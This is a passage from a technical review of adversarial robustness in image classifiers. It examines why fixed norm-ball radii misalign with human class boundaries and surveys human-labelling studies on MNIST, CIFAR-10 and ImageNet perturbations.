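Inputs can also be exempted based on the network's confidence. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) requires stability only where the network's confidence in its class reaches a threshold, and it searches for the lowest threshold at which the requirement holds. This exempts inputs near the network's decision boundary. But a network can be very confident about an image that people find ambiguous or would label differently.

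Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, instead let the classifier abstain. It may not assign different classes to two inputs within ε of each other, but it may abstain on either. This avoids the contradiction because compatibility between answers, as they define it, is not transitive. "Cat" and "truck" are each compatible with abstaining, but not with each other. A classifier that always abstains also meets the requirement, and *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) warns that a high rate of abstention makes a classifier trivial.

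### Turning people into an oracle

None of these approaches settles where the true boundary lies, so researchers still need the labelling oracle. But people may not give each image one fixed label, because their answer can depend on what else they are looking at. Raffman (1994), in *Vagueness without paradox*, considers 50 colour patches that run from red to orange in just noticeable steps. Two neighbouring patches can both look red when someone judges them as a pair, but get different answers when judged singly. An experimenter who shows the original and edited images side by side may therefore find fewer label changes than one who shows the edited image alone. A classifier receives one image at a time, so showing people one image at a time seems the fairer comparison.

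The class people assign also depends on how long they look. Tversky's participants sometimes took an E for an F when they saw it for a thousandth of a second on a noisy background, a mistake hardly anyone would make with a few seconds to look. It also depends on who is asked. Anyone can say whether a photograph looks grainy, but most people could not name the 200 species in the bird photographs, so the oracle for that task would have to be made up of birdwatchers.

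People also disagree, so the experimenter needs a rule for combining their answers. Tramèr and colleagues count an edit as changing the label if more than 70% of labellers agree on a new one. Suppose ten people look at an edited 3, and six read it as a 5 while four still read it as a 3. The edit fails under the 70% rule but would succeed under a simple majority. The strict rule is useful for showing that labels do change, because it leaves out doubtful cases. But a failed edit has not necessarily preserved the label, since only four of the ten people in this example kept it.

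Giving such an image the oracle's "garbage" value would group it with random noise, even though people can name two reasonable answers for an image that could be a 3 or a 5, and can rule out 8. For noise they can name none. The extra value also doesn't make the boundary of a class less sharp. The chain argument applies to every labelling with more than one value, and "garbage" counts as a value, so somewhere on the way from 3 to garbage a small step changes the oracle's answer.

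The label also depends on the task. A closed loop is a zero if the choices are digits and an O if they are letters. Editing a bird's wing markings can change the label if the classes are species, but not if the only relevant class is "bird". Philosophers of vagueness recognize this kind of dependence. Hyde and Raffman (2018), in *Notes to Sorites Paradox*, count comparison classes and contrasting categories as part of a vague word's context, and sometimes also the speaker's purposes and standards.

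The label of an original photograph can often be checked against a fact, such as the species of the bird photographed. An edited image may show a bird that never existed, in which case its label rests only on viewers' judgement. Such a label can still be true relative to a stated procedure that specifies the list of classes, the group of viewers, the viewing time, the way the images are presented and the rule for agreement. It is no more arbitrary than a measurement of loudness, which also depends on listeners and conditions.

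Goodman suggests a way to tell whether a procedure of this kind deserves trust. He thinks that when psychologists map colours or pitches by many different methods and get nearly the same map, that map has a good claim to be the standard. For labels, the test is whether the answer stays the same under reasonable changes to the people, the viewing time and the rule. A cleanly written 3 should pass easily, but an image halfway between a 3 and an 8 probably won't. If a benchmark gives such an image a single label, it will count some classifiers as wrong for an answer that a slightly different panel would have given.

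## Why a ball of fixed radius cannot follow a class boundary

Robust accuracy uses a single radius for a whole dataset. Whether that radius suits a particular image depends on how much someone would have to change the image before people put it in another class. Tramèr and colleagues define this distance, for an input x with true label y, as

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is a class other than y }.

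ε*(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that turns x into a member of another class. Perturbations that turn x into something that belongs to no class don't count. In the one-dimensional example, where the true boundary is at 0, ε* is 0.3 for the input 0.3 and 0.9 for the input −0.9.

For images, nobody can calculate ε*(x), because its definition uses the labelling oracle. An upper bound is easy to get, since ε*(x) can be no larger than the size of any edit that changes people's label. A lower bound is much harder, because it requires showing that no perturbation up to a certain size changes that label.

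### A radius below ε*(x) and a radius above it

Let x₂ be the nearest input to x that belongs to another class, at distance ε*(x). Suppose an input x₁ belongs to the same class as x but is further from x than x₂ is. If x is a photograph of a cat, x₁ could be the same photograph in brighter light.

If the radius ε is smaller than ε*(x), the ball contains neither x₁ nor x₂. A classifier can then be stable on the whole ball and still get x₁ wrong. Such a classifier is oversensitive to a change that people would ignore, and a test at radius ε cannot detect the mistake.

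If ε is at least ε*(x), the ball contains x₂, so a stable classifier gives x₂ the label y and is therefore undersensitive. Increasing the radius until the ball also contains x₁ doesn't help, because x₂ is nearer to x and is still in the ball.

The two errors are not equally bad. With a small radius the classifier *may* be wrong at x₁, but with a large one it *must* be wrong at x₂. In the one-dimensional example, a radius of 0.1 lets through a classifier with its threshold at 0.1, which mislabels the inputs between 0 and 0.1. But it also lets through the true labelling, and further tests could tell the two apart. A radius of 0.5 rejects the true labelling, and no further test can undo that. Someone unsure of ε*(x) should therefore choose a radius that is too small. (This concerns what the requirement allows. A network trained at a small radius may still keep its answer constant much further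 out.)

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that aiming for norm-bounded robustness "may be inherently futile" as a way to resist arbitrary adversarial examples. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, agrees that such robustness doesn't carry over to more realistic attacks, but defends work on it on the grounds that a classifier without it almost certainly lacks robustness to realistic attacks too. That seems right for a radius below ε*(x), but above it a classifier can fail the test because it changes its label where people would.

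### How large the radius can be

In the ℓ∞ norm, a radius of 0.5 limits the robust accuracy any classifier can reach, whatever the set of images. Each value in an image lies between 0 and 1, so it is at most 0.5 away from 0.5, and the ball around every image therefore contains the same uniform grey picture. To be correct and stable at both a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7, a classifier would have to give the grey picture both labels, which is impossible. With two equally common classes, robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed 50%, and with ten it cannot exceed 10%, which is what random guessing would achieve.

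People would call the grey picture garbage, so it doesn't put a limit on ε*(x). At a radius of 0.55, however, an attacker can turn any image into a 7 drawn at brightness 0.55 on a background of 0.45. The difference is about 25 steps on the 255-step scale, which should be enough to read the digit. Then ε*(x) is at most 0.55 for every digit other than a 7, and also for a 7, because the attacker can draw a 3 instead.

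The usual radii are much smaller than this, and *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to think these radii are safe. Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest distance was 0.737 on MNIST and 0.212 on CIFAR-10, both more than twice the usual radius. On a subset of ImageNet it was 0.180, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images. They also prove that if the classes are this far apart, some classifier is both accurate and stable at every data point, so there is no inherent tradeoff between robustness and accuracy.

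The proof is sound, but as in the one-dimensional example, distances between data points don't show where the true boundary lies. They only give upper bounds on ε*(x). On MNIST, the faint 7 shows that 0.737 is too high, and people have relabelled some digits after edits of just 0.3.

On CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance is 0.106, or about 27/255, so the argument would allow any radius up to that. But Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, treat 16/255 as a radius at which some perturbed images change people's answer and others don't. Random noise is less harmful than a chosen perturbation of the same size, yet according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, even noise makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable at a size of 0.2.

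Distances between dataset images are more useful for checking claims of very high robustness. The same guide notes that the median ℓ2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. Any claim that a defence has a typical robustness greater than 9 must therefore be mistaken.

### Images differ in how much change they can take

A single radius would still be unsuitable if someone worked out ε*(x) for every image, because the values would differ. In the ℓ2 norm, much depends on the size of the object. Suppose that an object fills a square of s by s pixels in a colour photograph, and that replacing it with something else changes each of its 3s² values by 0.5. The perturbation has an ℓ2 size of

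0.5 · √(3s²) ≈ 0.87 s.

This distance is about 17.3 for an object 20 pixels wide and about 173 for one 200 pixels wide, which nearly fills a 224-by-224 photograph. A radius of 100 would let an attacker replace the small object entirely, but not the large one by this method.

In the ℓ∞ norm, both replacements have size 0.5, so the object's size makes no difference, but its contrast with the background does. On a speed-limit sign in thick fog, the digits might be only 16/255 darker than their background. Drawing two more strokes of the same darkness then turns a 3 into an 8, a change of size 16/255. On the same sign in sunlight, strokes that faint would be hard to see beside the black ones, and drivers would still read a 3.

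To never force a wrong answer, the requirement must use a radius smaller than the lowest ε*(x) in the dataset. One photograph with a tiny or very faint object then limits the radius for all the others. Choosing a separate radius for each image would remove this problem, but it would require estimating ε*(x) for each one.

### Changes of the same size in different directions

Even a radius chosen for one image treats all directions alike. The 20-by-20 patch makes this easy to see. It covers less than 1% of the photograph, and changing it by 0.5 in every channel gives an ℓ2 size of 17.3. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values, the same ℓ2 size allows a change of only

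17.3 / √150,528 ≈ 0.045

per value, or about 11 steps out of 255. One of these perturbations can replace the only bird in a picture. The other, with random signs, is a fine grain over the whole picture. No ℓ2 ball around the photograph contains one without the other.

Tramèr and colleagues made such images from ImageNet photographs. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an ℓ2 distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry at a distance of 22. Next to each they show the original photograph with random noise of the same ℓ2 size, which they call imperceptible. That may be a little optimistic, since the noise averages more than 12/255 per value, and people in the bird experiment noticed most adversarial perturbations of 4/255. But even people who noticed the noise would not mistake the goldfinch for a pineapple. A classifier that is stable at a radius of 19 gives the pineapple image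 the same label as the original goldfinch. If it is stable only at smaller radii, it is not guaranteed to keep that label when the noise is added.

These examples don't show that current ImageNet radii are too large. At the usual ℓ2 radius of 3, an attacker who changes values by 0.5 can alter a patch less than 4 pixels wide, and a patch that small rarely determines a photograph's class. The conflict would appear if researchers increased the radius enough to cover the noise that people ignore.

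The ℓ∞ norm distinguishes the patch (0.5) from the grain (0.045). But a faint, meaningful pattern that covers the whole image can have the same ℓ∞ norm as random noise that means nothing to a viewer. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which a pattern of size 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, another ImageNet class.

Muthukumar and colleagues give a more extreme example with a photograph of a rose hip. They applied noise, motion blur and a change of colour saturation separately, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255, almost the largest possible. The picture still shows a rose hip after each change, but a fourth perturbation of the same size turns it into something else.

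They also measured 30 kinds of image corruption at five severity levels on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Many of the corruptions were as large in ℓ∞ as the differences between photographs of different classes. Any ℓ∞ limit that excluded those differences would also exclude several corruptions that keep the label. They assumed, without asking people, that the corruptions preserve the label. This looks reasonable for blur and noise, but they acknowledge that the worst weather effects remove most of the information in a picture.

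Stretching the ball, so that it reaches further in harmless directions than in harmful ones, would help with these cases.

### Shifts, rotations and lighting

Some changes that people barely notice are very large in every norm. Suppose a photograph shows cloth with vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. If the camera moves by one pixel, every black value becomes white and every white value becomes black, but the picture still shows the same cloth. This perturbation has the largest possible size in all three norms: 150,528 in ℓ0, about 388 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞.

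Lighting has a similar effect. Raising every pixel value by 0.1 produces a change with an ℓ2 size of about 39, twice that of the edit that replaced the goldfinch. Its ℓ∞ size is more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 radius.

Training a classifier for stability in a norm ball does not guarantee stability under changes such as rotations and shifts. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* by rotating images by up to 30 degrees and shifting them by up to about 10% of their width (3 pixels on MNIST). They tried 775 combinations per image and counted an image as correct only if the classifier labelled every version correctly. Accuracy fell from 98.65% to 1.20% for an MNIST classifier with ℓ∞ adversarial training, and from 99.31% to 26.02% for an ordinary one.

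A rotation of 30 degrees might change how people read a few digits, so the results for shifts alone are clearer evidence of oversensitivity. Under shifts, the adversarially trained MNIST classifier was 34.13% accurate and the ordinary one 89.80%, which suggests that adversarial training made oversensitivity to shifts much worse. This effect did not appear on CIFAR-10, where the adversarially trained network lost 21 points under shifts and the ordinary one lost 26.

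The problem persists in more recent networks. Shifman and Weiss (2024) report in *Lost in Translation* that moving an image by one pixel significantly changes how leading vision models represent it for about 40% of test images. Their method reduces the share of images on which a one-pixel shift can fool such models to below 5%, but lowers accuracy by 1%.

Training on the transformations also works better than training on a norm ball. When Engstrom and colleagues added random rotations and shifts to ordinary MNIST training, accuracy on the worst combination of rotation and shift rose from 26.02% to 95.79%. On ImageNet, the same approach added less than 3 points.

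Stretching the ball doesn't solve the problem with shifts. Every norm ball is convex, so a ball that contains two images also contains every blend of them. Averaging a handwritten 1 with a copy moved six pixels to the right gives two parallel strokes at half strength, which most people would hesitate to call a 1. Any ball around the original that contains the shifted digit also contains this double image.

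One can also replace the norm with a different distance. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) measures distance by how much brightness moves between pixels and how far, so moving 10% of an image's total brightness by one pixel gives a distance of 0.1. Moving the whole image by one pixel gives a distance of 1, which is small compared with rearranging the picture. But suppose closing a 3 into an 8 requires moving a tenth of the ink by five pixels. The distance is then only 0.5, so a ball large enough for the one-pixel shift also contains the 8.

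### Is there a distance that fits the classes?

Tramèr and colleagues ask what it would take for a distance to avoid all of these conflicts. They call a distance *aligned* with the oracle if, for every input x, every input with the same label as x is closer to x than every input with a different label. Formally, whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x),

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

If any x, x₁ and x₂ break this rule, the distance and the oracle are misaligned. If the distance were aligned, some ball around x would contain the examples of x's class that one wants to cover and none from any other class. The paper's lemma states that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle.

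The proof constructs a perfect classifier from an aligned distance, and an aligned distance from a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance for digits, a classifier can store one labelled example of each digit and give any new digit the label of the nearest example. The example of the right class is always closer than the other nine, so the label is always right. Conversely, a perfect classifier f can be used to define a distance dist(x, x′) that is 0 if f(x) = f(x′) and 1 otherwise. All members of a class are then at distance 0 from each other and at distance 1 from everything else, which satisfies the definition of an aligned distance.

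Pixel distances are far from this ideal. In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave each test image the label of its nearest training image in ℓ∞, using the whole training set instead of one example per class. This mislabeled about 21% of MNIST digits and 82% of CIFAR-10 photographs. (The column heading for these figures is "accuracy", but the text treats them as error rates, which is consistent with the figures being higher for harder datasets.) In all five of their datasets, some images of the same class are the maximum ℓ∞ distance apart.

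The lemma is correct, but the definition of alignment is very strict. Even distance on the number line doesn't meet it when the class boundary is at 0, where a single comparison is enough to classify any input. The input 0.1 is closer to −0.1, which has the other label, than to 5, which has the same one. No norm can be aligned with human classes of images, or with any classes that meet at a boundary, because an input near the boundary is closer to some inputs of another class than to most of its own. Misalignment in this sense therefore doesn't distinguish a poor norm from a good one.

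Even if finding the right distance is as hard as the task, one can still build a useful distance. Networks label most ordinary photographs correctly, and one can use a network to compute a distance that is right for most pairs. But such a distance inherits the network's weaknesses. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that all distances computed by neural networks are open to adversarial attacks.

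More importantly, a specification doesn't have to compare all pairs of inputs, as the definition does. For each x, it can list only edits that people have good reason to consider harmless, such as a shift of one pixel, a slight change in brightness or a change of at most 1/255 per value. The classifier must keep its label under those edits, but the specification doesn't constrain its label under any others. The specification is correct as long as no listed edit changes the true label, even if it omits most edits that preserve the true label.

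The lemma doesn't imply that such a list is hard to write, because the list can't be turned into a classifier. You can know that a one-pixel shift preserves the class of every digit without knowing whether a new digit is a 3 or an 8. The proof requires comparing the new digit with the ten stored examples, and the list contains no such comparisons.

A specification can also include particular edits that change the label. If labellers agree that an edited 3 has become a 5, the specification can require the classifier to answer 5 for that image. The classifier may still be oversensitive or undersensitive on inputs the specification doesn't cover.

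## How people label images inside and outside the ball

Researchers can find an upper bound on ε*(x) by editing the image x and asking people what they see. Tramèr and colleagues did this with handwritten digits in 2020, and their study is still the clearest evidence that a classifier can be stable on a ball but mislabel some of the images in it. Researchers have since found that people assign some photographs to a new class after changes within the usual CIFAR-10 radius, while other photographs keep their class under changes many times larger than any commonly used radius.

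### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that looks for a small edit that turns one digit into another. In the ℓ0 norm, it works as follows for a handwritten 8:

1. It takes the training images of all other digits and makes copies that it rotates by up to 20 degrees, shifts by up to 6 pixels, slants or resizes. People should still read these copies as the same digits.
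2. It picks the copy closest to the 8, which is a 3 in the paper's example.
3. It marks the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5 and groups them into clusters, three in this case.
4. It applies every combination of clusters to the 8, which gives eight candidates.
5. A second network, which has learned to generate digits, scores how plausible each candidate is as a member of its new class, and the program uses these scores to choose one.

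In the example, one of the three clusters is enough to turn the 8 into a 3. Steps 3 to 5 halve the number of changed pixels on average.

In the simpler ℓ∞ version, the program chooses a target digit that resembles the original, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1, and moves each pixel towards its value in the target by at most 0.3 or 0.4.

The program edited 100 random test digits in each of these ways. One author also edited 50 random digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. Then 40 people each labelled 100 digits, half unedited and half drawn at random from the edited digits. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label.

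| Edit | Who made it | Share of digits that people relabelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 0% |
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average | program | 55% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | program | 21% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | author | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | program | 37% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | author | 88% |

The evaluators were careful. All of them agreed on 98 of the 100 unedited digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

The study is small. Forty people each judged 50 edited digits, making 2,000 judgements of at least 350 edited images, so an image had fewer than six judges on average. One or two votes could decide whether an edit succeeded. The ℓ0 counts also seem to contain an error, since 55 relabelled digits, 34 that kept their label and 18 without a consensus add up to 107. But these problems are far too small to explain the difference between 0% and 88%.

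The shares are also lower bounds, because a failed edit shows only that one attempt failed. At 0.4, the program changed the label of 37% of the digits and a person with an editor changed 88%, so the program must have missed most of the available edits. At 0.3, the two methods gave similar results, so the true share may be only a little above a quarter, though someone with more patience could still find more edits that work.

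### What robust classifiers answered

Tramèr and colleagues then tested six classifiers on the digits that people had relabelled, and counted how often each one gave the new label. ABS and Binary-ABS are robust digit classifiers from 2019, and the sparse classifier is a defence against edits to a few pixels.

| Classifier | ℓ0 edits | ℓ∞ edits, 0.3 | ℓ∞ edits, 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
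| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training, radius 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse classifier | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| ℓ2 adversarial training, radius 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

Every robust classifier agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did. In the most extreme case, Binary-ABS had a robust accuracy of 60% at a radius of 0.4 by the original labels, but it matched people on only 8% of the digits they had relabelled within that radius.

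Some of these tests go beyond what a defence was designed for, such as edits of 0.4 on a network trained at a radius of 0.3. The 0.3 column is also based on only about 20 digits, so the ordinary network's 33% is about seven of them. It does better at 0.4 because a larger edit is more likely to change a network's answer. The ordinary network isn't a good alternative either, because an attack at 0.3 changes its answer on every test digit, and it still misses two thirds of the digits that really did change.

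When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at a series of ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people fell as the radius grew. Surprisingly, the damage extended beyond the training radius. A network trained at 0.2 keeps the original label on only 6% of digits under attack at 0.3, yet it is more undersensitive than an ordinary network to edits of 0.3 and above.

These two results are compatible. An attacker needs only one direction in which the network's prediction changes to lower robust accuracy, and that direction can be meaningless to people. Undersensitivity depends on the direction that leads to another digit, where the prediction can stay the same much further from the original image.

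### A correct certificate for wrong answers

For 87% of test digits, the certified digit classifier provably returns the original label y everywhere within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. Because this result is proven, it can't be an artifact of a weak attack, as an attack-based score could be.

Tramèr and colleagues ran this classifier on all 100 digits that their program had edited at 0.4, including those that people had not relabelled. It returned the original label for 96% of them but agreed with people on 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 digits edited by hand, it agreed with people on 12%, about the same as random guessing among ten digits.

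People relabelled 37% of the images in the first set and 88% in the second, so a program that always repeated the original label would agree with them on 63% and 12%. The classifier did no better than this, since the edits had almost no effect on its answers.

The certificate is still true, but it guarantees only that the classifier keeps the dataset's label, whatever people would call the edited image. If someone edits a 3 into a 5 within the radius and the classifier still outputs 3, it behaves as the proof guarantees. Concluding that 3 is the *right* answer requires assuming that the edit preserved the true label, which is false for most of these digits.

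One can estimate how many digits this affects. If the hand-edited digits are typical, 88% of all digits have an image of another class within 0.4. Since 87% have a certificate, at least

87% + 88% − 100% = 75%

have both. For those digits, the certificate amounts to a proof that the classifier makes a mistake inside the ball, and so it can be right on the whole ball for at most 25% of digits. Fifty edited digits is a small sample, but even if the true share were 75% instead of 88%, the overlap would still be at least 62%.

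This classifier does well on ordinary test digits because the test set contains no digits like the edited ones. The result isn't evidence against certificates at radii where people's labels are constant.

### CIFAR-10 photographs at the usual radius

Before 2020, work on photographs had already shown that perturbations could change how people label an image, but at radii larger than the usual 8/255. As Tramèr and colleagues report, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) showed that ℓ∞ perturbations of 25/255 can reliably fool people who label CIFAR-10 images. Other researchers used perturbations of 32/255 to move images gradually from one CIFAR-10 class to another. By then, two groups were trying to train classifiers to be stable at that radius. The usual radius is a quarter as large, so perturbations within it seemed fairly unlikely to change people's labels.

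In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that their best model mislabelled under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, assigned each of these images to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The people worked at their own pace in batches of 100 and labelled the clean versions afterwards.

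The team called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not, which is about 7% of the whole test set. The invalid images are of two kinds:

- In 39% of them, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. One such image started as a cat, and the perturbation gave it the features of a bird.
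- The rest show no clear object.

The paper's estimate of human accuracy on the benchmark comes from the same data. An average person labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. Adding the 7,371 images that the network got right gives 90.46%. (GPT-4 labelled only 44.12% correctly, which gives 85.31%.)

This figure is close to a ceiling that Bartoldson and colleagues had predicted by a different method. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts and qualities of synthetic images, fitted a formula to the results, and extrapolated to a network of unlimited size with unlimited perfect data. The loss levels off at 0.48, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. They conclude that robust accuracy cannot reach 100%, because some attacked images no longer match their labels.

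That conclusion seems right, but the close match shouldn't carry much weight. A second formula, fitted to the same kind of experiments, levels off at 0.52, and the paper's own conversion turns this into 87%. The estimate of human accuracy has weaknesses too:

- All three people belonged to the research team. They knew the ten classes well and knew that the images had been attacked.
- All the images came from attacks on a single model. A different model would produce different perturbations, perhaps with a different effect on people.
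- The 90.46% assumes that people would correctly label every attacked image that the network labelled correctly. Nobody showed them those images.

People also mislabel clean images. Their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, so their clean accuracy was 85% or 89%, depending on whether the 25% is a proportion or a difference in percentage points. Between 30% and 40% of the errors behind the 90.46% would therefore probably have occurred without the attack.

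The assumption about the other 7,371 images matters most for undersensitivity. If a perturbation makes people see a cat as a bird but the network still labels it "cat", the benchmark counts the image as a success and the study excludes it. The network's label differed from the original for all 2,629 images in the study, so the study could not have found any cases of undersensitivity.

It found the reverse of the MNIST result. On about 280 images, the network gave the same answer as most people, and the benchmark marked it wrong. Removing all the invalid images from the benchmark, as Bartoldson and colleagues suggest, raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

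They also point out that the weaker attacks used in training can create invalid images. One attacked training image labeled "horse" can look like a dog, and adversarial training then teaches the network to answer "horse". A small radius could produce undersensitivity on photographs in this way, but they give only an example and don't count how often it happens.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a robust classifier for CIFAR-100, a dataset of equally small photographs in 100 classes. It reports that perturbations of 8/255 that fooled the classifier "not infrequently" had a similar effect on people. The evidence is informal. A lecture audience saw some of the attacked images with a short list of classes and chose the class the attacker had aimed for. A short list makes agreement easier, since viewers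 can't name anything that isn't on it. Still, this is a second robust model for which attacks at this radius sometimes change what people see.

### ImageNet photographs at ten times the usual radius

The main study of larger photographs is Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023). They used ImageNet photographs of animals, grouped into nine broad classes: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. They used a "guide" network to search for a perturbation within a given ℓ2 radius that would move an image either away from its true class or towards a chosen one. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each image for a fifth of a second and then picked one of the nine classes.

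Perturbations guided by an ordinary network hardly changed people's answers, even at a radius of 30. When the guide was a network adversarially trained at a radius of 3, about 90% of people's answers at radius 30 differed from the original class. When the search targeted a particular class, people chose that class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing.

Many of the perturbed images must have looked like a different animal, because people picked the attacker's chosen animal 60% of the time, far more often than they would by guessing. The 90% result is weaker evidence. Participants had to pick an animal, so someone who recognised nothing and guessed would be wrong eight times out of nine, or 89% of the time. That result alone could therefore mean that the images looked like nothing in particular.

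The short viewing time doesn't explain the effect either, since changing it between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference. The effect also didn't depend on the source of the pictures. When the starting images were photographs from the internet and social media, people still chose the target 55% of the time.

A radius of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs, and Gaziv and colleagues estimate that *random* perturbations up to that size don't change people's answers. But a radius of 30 is ten times the radius researchers usually use for training and testing. Spreading the change evenly over all 150,528 values allows about 20/255 per value at a radius of 30 and 2/255 at a radius of 3.

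The best evidence about smaller radii is the radius at which steering begins to work. By the team's measure, people first choose the target class more than 10% of the time at a radius of about 9, with the most effective guide. Steering should therefore succeed less than 10% of the time at a radius of 3.

The same reasoning applies to the usual ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Changing every value by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 4/255 × √150,528 ≈ 6.1, so the whole ℓ∞ ball fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 6.1, which is also below 9.

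This does not prove that the usual radii are safe, because the guides are imperfect models of human vision. Gaziv and colleagues stress that their results are lower bounds, and a better guide might steer people at a smaller radius.

Second, the nine classes are very broad. The full ImageNet list has 1,000 classes, many of which differ only in detail. Turning one breed of terrier into another may take much less change than turning a dog into a crab. For the narrower classes that the benchmark uses, ε*(x) could be well below what this experiment suggests.

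The networks trained at a radius of 3 also changed their answers on these images, and needed only about half as much perturbation as people did, so they are not undersensitive here. A classifier that was stable at a radius of 30 would be undersensitive, because it would still answer "dog" for images that most people take for something else. These results don't settle whether robust networks share people's boundaries more generally.

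### Large changes that people can ignore

In other cases, the ball is too small. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over photographs, similar to the overlays websites use to block bots. Six people sorted the images into ten classes without a time limit, seeing 25 images at each of four opacity levels.

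People's accuracy stayed above 93% at every level, even the highest, where the pattern is half opaque. An ordinary network's accuracy fell sharply at the lowest level above zero. At the highest level, the best of the five networks compared misclassified about 13% of the images that people got right.

A pattern overlaid at half opacity can move a pixel halfway to the pattern's colour, a change of up to 0.5, or about 128/255. This is 32 times the usual ℓ∞ radius for ImageNet. A ball large enough to include every image altered this way also contains the uniform grey image, so no radius would handle these patterns correctly.

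Training on the patterns themselves works much better. A network with the ordinary one's design came close to human accuracy after this training. It generalised to new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to new colours. People needed no training for any of this. The human sample is small (150 judgements per level), but the gap between people and the ordinary network is too large for that to matter.

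*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing attacks with human viewers, studied six attacks with no pixel-norm limit. Three change colours, and three use image-generating models to alter the picture. The target network had adversarial training at 4/255, so these attacks test it outside the ball that its training covered. They succeeded on 8% to 92% of the photographs, depending on the attack. The most successful one recolours whole regions, such as a wall or an animal's skin.

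In the human part of the study, 346 participants each rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Real photographs averaged between 0.59 and 1.03, depending on the experiment. Altered ones averaged between −0.52 and −1.69, so people noticed the changes from all six attacks.

But the participants never named the object. Everyone would probably still call a lizard in the wrong colour a lizard, which would make the network oversensitive. Another attack produces essentially new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals, and people might well have labelled those differently. Fazlija and colleagues' definition requires that people would still give the same label, but their experiment tests a different part of the definition, whether people notice a modification. The experiment shows that robustness at 4/255 offers little protection against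 some visible changes, but not how many of those changes preserve the class.

Large changes can also make an image unrecognisable to people without changing the label the network gives it. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) searched for such changes by reversing the usual attack, keeping the network's loss on the original label low while pushing the perturbation beyond a given ℓ2 distance. On CIFAR-10, the network kept the original label for all of these images, with almost full confidence, at distances of up to 16.

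In a pilot study, five people labelled some of the images and could answer "cannot tell". Their accuracy was 85% on clean images, 88% at a distance of 2.5, 63% at 5, 37% at 8 and 8% at 16, where they chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time.

Most of the images had become "garbage" rather than members of another class, so this is not quite undersensitivity. The original label is no worse than any other for such images, and the problem is that the classifier assigns it full confidence. Adversarial training did not help, as a network with a robust accuracy of 45% still kept the original label on all of these images at the largest distance.

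The pilot has only 12 to 23 judgements for most distances, so the exact percentages mean little. At a distance of 16, random noise of the same size reduced people's accuracy to 5%, so the perturbations were no harder for people than noise. The perturbations are distinctive because they didn't change the network's answer.

Together with the previous results, the pilot again shows that the size of a perturbation is a poor guide to whether it changes the label people give an image. People labeled images perturbed by an ℓ2 distance of 2.5 as accurately as clean ones. Perturbations in the usual CIFAR-10 ball have an ℓ2 size of at most 1.74, yet some of them turn a cat into a bird.

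### Which radii are safe

A radius is safe for a dataset if no perturbation within it changes people's label for any image. Human studies can show that a radius is unsafe but can't prove that it is safe, because they only cover perturbations that someone has found. The table therefore gives a judgement based on the evidence so far.

| Dataset | Radius | Does the original label still hold throughout the ball? |
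| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.3 in ℓ∞ (usual) | Not for at least a fifth to a quarter of digits |
| MNIST | 0.4 in ℓ∞ | Not for most digits |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in ℓ∞ (usual) | For most images, but at least 7% become unclear or look like another class |
| CIFAR-10 | 25/255 in ℓ∞ | No, people are reliably fooled |
| ImageNet | 3 in ℓ2 or 4/255 in ℓ∞ (usual) | Probably for most images if the classes are broad, unknown for the full list |
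| ImageNet | 30 in ℓ2 | Not for most images |

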